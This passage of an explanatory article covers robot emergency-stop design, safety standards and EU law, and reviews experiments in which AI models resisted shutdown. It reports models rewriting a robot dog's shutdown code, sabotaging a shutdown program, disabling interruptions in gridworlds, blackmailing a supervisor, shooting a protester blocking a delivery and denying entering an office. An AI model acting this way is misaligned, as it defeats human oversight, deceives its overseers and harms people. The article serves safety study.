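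Teegavarapu and colleagues also studied when people step in. Eight people supervised simulated robots for about 200,000 steps. They tended to take over when progress had stalled for a while, rather than after a single bad action. A robot penalised for interventions might therefore learn to look as if it is making progress. It could do this without being strong or knowing about the button, though nobody in the study observed this behaviour.

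A correction usually helps the robot finish, but a stop only takes time. Amin and colleagues' robot loses 1 point for every step until it succeeds, and the robot in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* loses 0.05. If the program keeps counting while the second robot stands still, a stop of 200 steps loses it 10 points, as many as it earns for success. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, a robot gets 0 instead of 1 if the attempt runs out of time. If the developers delete the attempt, the stop doesn't directly reduce the robot's return. Whether being stopped reduces reward, the first of the five conditions, can therefore depend on how a program handles an unfinished recording.

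### What an emergency stop does

The takeovers in these experiments pass through the robot's software. Pressing the red button on an industrial emergency stop instead forces open two sets of electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. A safety relay or safety controller detects that the current has stopped and cuts the power to the motors, or blocks the electronics that let them produce force. Springs close the brakes as soon as they lose the power holding them open. The policy can keep sending commands, but the motors no longer respond. Releasing the button doesn't restart the robot, because someone has to reset it first.

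The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Suitable for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motor power goes off at once | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | No |

ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops, requires the stop function to be available at all times and to take priority over everything else the machine does. The button is meant to supplement other protection, not replace it.

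ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers that other protection. It distinguishes an emergency stop from a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger by itself. If the child in Riedl's example walked through a light curtain, a row of light beams around the robot, the arm would stop before anyone reached for a button. The standard's 2025 revision makes the reliability requirements for safety functions more explicit, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

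### What the robot could still do

Cutting the cable, the most obvious form of sabotage, stops the robot just as pressing the button does, because the circuits carry current during normal work. A robot that tore the button off the wall would most likely stop itself and lose reward, so it would learn to leave the button alone. To disable the button, the robot would have to jam it so that nobody could press it, or bridge the contacts in both circuits without the safety controller detecting the change. Either is much harder than the single "disable" action in Riedl and Harrison's grid.

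The circuit can't help if nobody reaches the button, and a mobile robot could block the way to it or push a person away. If the button is on the robot's back, the robot could work with its back to a wall or drive off when someone approaches.

For a fixed arm inside a fence, putting the button outside the fence solves most of this problem, because the arm can't reach the button or the person pressing it. Light curtains and laser scanners also help with mobile robots, because they work without anyone having to reach a button. But a robot that loses time whenever a scanner detects someone may learn to work where people rarely go, or to pile boxes where people would otherwise walk.

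### Wireless and software stops

A wireless emergency stop lets the operator keep the button in hand, so the robot can't easily block the way to it. But the stop then depends on a radio link, so the transmitter sends a signal continuously, and the receiver stops the robot if the signal is lost. IEC 60204-1 requires an automatic stop when losing the link could be dangerous, and it doesn't allow a wireless button to be a machine's only emergency stop.

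If the robot stops whenever it loses the signal, a steel wall that blocks the signal also interrupts its work. The robot would therefore learn to work where reception is good instead of behind the wall.

A stop command in an app or a control program offers less protection, because it may run on the same computer as the robot's policy. A network that only outputs joint movements can't alter that program. An AI agent that writes and runs code for the robot might be able to, unless its designers deny it permission to change the stop. Researchers have tested this situation with a language model and a robot dog. Many certified safety controllers also run programs, so the important question is whether the robot's controller can change the stop's software. In training with *UniIntervene++* (2026), an AI agent learns when to step in and correct the robot, while human override remains available as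 a separate, external safety layer.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When a robot arm bolted to the floor loses power, its brakes hold it in place. A humanoid keeps its balance only by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. In a category 1 stop, the humanoid could kneel or sit down before the power goes off.

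But then the stop depends on the robot's balance software, a dependence the emergency circuit was designed to remove. Designers can limit this with a separate timer that cuts the power after a few seconds whatever the robot is doing, though a robot that hasn't knelt by then will fall. People may hesitate to press a button that could wreck an expensive machine. A learning robot would also lose far more time to a fall than to a short pause, so it would gain more by avoiding the stop.

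Existing standards don't deal with this problem properly. In arguing for a new standard, the British standards body BSI notes that the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots and that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around. Balancing robots were already in use when BSI wrote this. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance, on legs, wheels or otherwise. It had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so the standard should be ready around mid-2028.

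It will cover factories and other industrial sites, not homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they completed 56 percent of the trials. A home usually has no fence, light curtain or trained operator, so stopping the robot depends more on whoever is there.

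### What European law will require

The European Union's *Machinery Regulation* (2023) recognises that some machines can learn new actions and become more autonomous. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, most of its provisions apply from 20 January 2027, and machines that reach the EU market before then follow the 2006 directive.

The regulation keeps the general requirement for an emergency stop and adds rules for machines whose behaviour evolves. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. A robot that barricaded its stop button would break both rules, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for whether a robot has learned to do so.

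The EU Machinery Regulation's strictest procedure, assessment by an independent body, applies to only six categories of product, according to the European Parliament's summary. They include safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. The certification company Nemko adds, in its *EU Machinery Regulation*, that machines with such systems built in are also on the list. A robot that learns to stack blocks but has a conventional emergency stop needn't fall into either category, because its learning software doesn't perform the safety function, even though that software might learn to keep people away from the button.

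Humanoids may fall under the stricter procedure because a learned balance controller that has to lower the robot safely during a stop arguably performs part of the safety function. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, manufacturers usually rely on European standards for the technical details. The German standards body DIN lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard too, but on the current timeline it will arrive about 18 months after the regulation begins to apply.

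## Have AI systems that can see a stop button resisted it?

In February 2026 Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, tested this with a robot dog. According to its *Technical Report*, a large language model received images from the dog's camera and sent it movement commands to patrol a room. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". If someone pressed it, the robot would shut down on its next action.

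In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the robot's shutdown code. Palisade Research reported that the model resisted in 2 of 100 simulated trials when researchers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

The lower rate on the physical robot may be due to chance. If the true rate were 52 percent, ten trials would still produce three or fewer cases of resistance about one time in seven. Ten trials would also be too few to show that the instruction prevents all resistance on a physical robot. A model that resisted 2 percent of the time would have an 82 percent chance of not resisting in any of the ten.

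In these cases the person had already pressed the button. The model could keep the press from taking effect because the stop depended on software that the model could change. A hardwired emergency stop would have cut power to the motors regardless of the code.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade had already studied the same behaviour without a robot. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models.

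In the task Thorstad describes, a model solves a list of maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. Partway through, it receives a message that running the command again will start a program that shuts it down. The model counts as resisting if it still manages to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

Telling the models in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they stated that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction."

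Where the instruction was placed also affected whether models obeyed it. Developers can put standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which the model receives before the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The effect of placement is a problem for robot makers, who would naturally put a rule about the stop button in the system prompt and use the user's message for everyday tasks.

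Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the study: nothing in the task could cause serious harm, it is a single study of a single task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions can remove the resistance. The point about Grok 4 is right for the trials in which the user's message told the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, three models resisted nearly every time. The robot dog experiment partly addresses the objection about a single task, since patrolling a room has little in common with a maths test, although the same organisation ran both experiments.

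Thorstad also finds the high rates without an instruction to allow shutdown unsurprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. This is a fair defence of the models, but it is also very close to Riedl's reason for expecting a block-stacking robot to disable its stop button.

### Did the models misunderstand their instructions?

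Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models simply didn't know which of two instructions to follow. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it was told that the next request would shut it down before it could submit its answers.

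The researchers then changed the instructions and counted how often the model made the next request straight away. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning of a shutdown message, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
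| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so the 7 percent in the first row doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent. The model often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. With the advance warning, some failures were real attempts to interfere with the shutdown program, while in others the model only looked around the computer.

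Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out its reasoning before acting. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be a trick. It questioned whether the message was part of the real puzzle in 33 percent of the failures under the original instructions and 89 percent of those after the advance warning. A room with a big red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN" may look just as contrived to a model.

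The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a "survival drive". They also tested the clearest instructions on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, even when it was going to be wiped and replaced.

A participant in a one-week project programme at BlueDot independently checked part of this, using Palisade's code and o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction in the system prompt. Palisade had found resistance in 23.4 percent of a larger sample, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The model never resisted in another 100 runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

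A model can pass every run of a test and still pose a meaningful risk. A model that resisted 0.3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 runs without resisting. If people stopped a robot once a day and it resisted at the same rate, it would resist about once a year. Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they expect that resistance could return in a suitably modified test.

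Palisade had also tested clearer instructions. Futurism quoted its finding that removing the ambiguity reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it, even when the prompt is quite stringent". Palisade added that AI models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. The two groups agree that wording has a large effect, and disagree mainly about what that implies about the models.

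### Finishing the job is motive enough

In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, a reader objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that a model works out that a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, and that a clear instruction outweighs this reasoning without removing it. The instruction might stop the model from interfering with its own shutdown, but it wouldn't cover every other unwelcome action that could help with a task. The reader also expected the reasoning to become stronger as developers train models with reward on longer tasks.

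One of the researchers replied that a model might avoid shutdown only because it would interrupt the task it has been given, or because training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. The researcher thought that the first reason and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain the results. The reader answered that the first reason was what had originally caused concern, because it applies to so many tasks.

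Riedl's argument depends only on the narrow tendency, since a frozen robot stacks fewer blocks whether or not it values its own existence. In the last version of Google DeepMind's test, the models had already finished their work, and they allowed the shutdown every time. This fits both LeCun's point that a robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee and Russell's point that it does have a reason before then. But a robot on patrol never finishes its work, and many other robots go straight from one job to the next, so a shutdown would nearly always interrupt their work.

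The difference between the two tendencies matters more for choosing a remedy. If the trouble is a conflict between two instructions, developers can say which comes first, but if a model had a general tendency to preserve itself, they would have to look for it where no task was at stake. There are hints of behaviour that the narrow tendency explains less easily. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model.

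### Language models in the off-switch world

The off-switch world, where A2C learned to disable the interruptions and Rainbow didn't, allows a closer comparison with robots that learn from reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of this world and eight other small worlds. The models had no training in these worlds. They saw a grid of symbols and a list of possible moves, without any explanation of the goal, the rewards or what counted as safe.

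Each run lasted at most 50 steps. The table shows the average reward and a safety score, which is meant to measure how well the agent does without penalising it for being interrupted. For comparison, the first three rows give approximate scores, calculated from the rules of the world, for three simple strategies.

| Behaviour or model | Safety score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the direct route | 42 | −4 |
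| Always disables the interruptions first | 38 | 38 |
| Never reaches the goal | −50 | −50 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 | −8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 | −33.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 | −46.6 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking took the direct route and let the tile interrupt it, so its scores suggested that it was indifferent to interruption. But when Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had left the button alone because it hadn't recognized that anything could stop it. It had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect, and when the tile shut it down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

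None of the four models scored like an agent that reliably disables the interruptions. The two GPT models scored poorly mostly because they often failed to reach the goal, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would treat a stop button they understood.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, explained to Claude Sonnet 4.6 how the off-switch world worked, but not which actions were unsafe. Claude was told to navigate to the target efficiently and wrote out its whole route in advance. Instead of going straight to the target, it took the detour over the button, a route A2C had needed training to find. Claude kept no memory between attempts in this version of the test, so it must have worked out the route from the description.

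Çağatan and Zhao tested different models, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the model that misread the tile walked into it, while the model with an explanation of the world disabled the interruptions. If a model scores as safe without understanding its surroundings, a better model that replaces it could therefore score as unsafe. This supports part of Riedl's prediction, that the problem would appear in robots once they could make sense of what they saw.

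Gallego then gave the model a warning whenever it stepped on the button, the only unsafe action in this world. The warning said only that the action at that step was dangerous. After every three attempts, the model reviewed them and rewrote its own instructions. It soon switched to the direct route and stayed off the button. This worked even when half of the harmless steps also produced a warning. When the model reviewed only its rewards, without warnings, it kept using the button.

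Claude wrote a rule to avoid cell B, the button, as a "dangerous hazard", and to treat cell I, the interruption tile, as safe. This produces the right behaviour in that grid, but the rule doesn't mention letting people stop the robot. It wouldn't apply in a workshop with a different switch, or with a door that kept the operator out. Thornley had raised the same doubt about penalties for blocking one person's way to a button.

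The results for Gemini 3 Flash were less clear. It often failed to reach the goal and rarely stepped on the button, with or without warnings.

### Training the models further with reward

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models with reward in four of their other worlds, but not in the off-switch world, to see whether experience would correct unsafe behaviour. The most relevant of the four has a shortcut that the agent isn't supposed to take. The agent loses points for taking it only when a supervisor is present, but its safety score falls either way.

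Before the training, the models did so badly that their rewards and safety scores hardly differed. Afterwards, the largest model had a reward of about 40 and a safety score of about 25, so it had learned both to do the task and to use the shortcut. A model half its size reached a reward of about 25 and a safety score of about 10 in two of three runs. Çağatan and Zhao stopped training the largest model before its scores had fully settled because they lacked the computing power to continue.

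The paper attributes this result to the models' early competence. A language model can read the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so it finds the shortcut almost at once and rarely tries the longer route. Training then strengthens the habit. When the prompt encouraged exploration, the model took longer to settle on the shortcut but still did so.

In another of the four worlds, some of the smaller models learned to walk into water, which ended the run. They seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, and a short run lost fewer points than a long one spent wandering. This resembles the earlier case of a robot that presses its own stop button because continuing would only lose it points.

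Training steadily improved the models when the reward measured what the designers wanted, as in a world where the position of the lava changed. The failures came mainly from rewards that left out something the designers wanted, as a reward only for stacked blocks does for a robot.

### Knowing about buttons in advance

Riedl and Harrison's agent learned to disable its button only if someone had pressed it during training. The model that controlled Palisade's robot dog didn't need that experience, because it could recognise a shutdown button from its pretraining and the label made clear what this one was.

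Many of the remedies for a learning robot therefore don't help with a language model that already knows what a shutdown is and learns nothing during its patrol. These include Safe-Sarsa, the simulation proposed by Riedl and Harrison, and freezing the network before the robot goes to work.

People can tell a language model to leave its stop button alone, which they can't do with a Q-learner because it doesn't process language. One such instruction cut the simulated dog's resistance from 52 cases in 100 to 2. Instructions are easy to write and change, but the maths study shows that their effect can depend heavily on exact wording and placement.

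Reward may still have influenced these models before anyone gave them a shutdown button. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them more likely to resist interruption. If a model gets reward in training by working around missing files and broken programs, it may treat a shutdown program as another obstacle. That would fit the evidence that o3 followed its grader more closely as training went on. A proper test would compare the same model before and after such training, with a stop button present both times.

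The dog trials support perception more strongly than the other four conditions. The model used a camera to see a person press the button, and it connected this with its own shutdown. A large label made that easier than it would have been with an unmarked switch or an electrician walking towards a fuse box.

The trials also show that a model that has finished training will sometimes act on what it knows, though much less often after a clear instruction. They support the condition about lost reward only indirectly. Shutdown would have ended the dog's patrol and left the maths models' problems unsolved, but none of them were receiving reward at the time. The trials don't show whether a robot could discover through its own learning that disabling its button is useful, because the model started with the relevant knowledge.

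The models could resist mainly because they could change software. They may also be able to influence the people who control the button. Thorstad recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A robot that can talk or send messages could likewise hinder its operator without moving.

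### Using a body to stay on

Nobody seems to have published a trial yet in which a language model uses a robot's body to keep a person from a stop button. But models have become better at controlling robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, handled objects better than the best models built specifically for robots.

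AI systems' control of robots is still uneven. When Anthropic had Claude use a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, Claude could get the dog behind the ball and aim it towards home, but controlled the push poorly. Standing in a doorway would take much less precision than pushing the ball, though jamming a button so that nobody could press it might take more.

Models don't reliably refuse dangerous robot tasks either. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a model built for robots controlled real two-armed robots. In 300 trials of five deliberately hazardous tasks, the testers recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. But these models were following instructions, whereas a robot that blocked its stop button would be acting on its own initiative.

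An experiment from November 2026 comes closer. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) let language models steer a simulated delivery robot that had several tools, including a gun. In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. In another, a man was beating a worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot him in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

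A person on the way to a robot's stop button poses much the same problem for the robot as a person blocking a door, because both could keep it from finishing its job. GPT-5.6 dealt with that problem by force, without being instructed to. The results for the three models that never shot anyone are encouraging, but a model that would shoot in 5 percent of runs has about a one in five chance of never shooting in 30 runs of a scene. Shooting is also much more extreme than closing a door or standing in the way, so a model that would never shoot a protester might still do either of those to keep someone from its stop button.

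Good behaviour in a text test may not carry over to a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the model steering a simulated robot. In the written version, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and, in 62 of 100 simulations, denied it despite knowing or suspecting it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in a home.

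None of the six situations seems to have involved a stop button. The difference between text-based tests and robots also matters when interpreting Google DeepMind's results. A model that lets itself be shut down in 1,000 runs of a maths test has received a written message announcing the shutdown. A robot may only glimpse someone crossing the room with a hand out, and it has to recognise that the person wants to stop it before it can apply any instruction about shutdown.
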